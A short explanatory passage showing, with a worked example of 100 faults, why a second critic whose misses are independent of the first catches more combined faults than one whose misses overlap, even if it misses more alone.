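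Whether critics miss the same faults can change which one a developer should add. Suppose the first critic misses 30 of 100 faults. One candidate also misses 30, including 20 that the first critic misses, so 20 get past both. Another candidate misses 40, but its mistakes are independent of the first critic's, so only 12 get past both. The second candidate is the better one to add even though it misses more faults on its own, as long as it doesn't raise many more false alarms.
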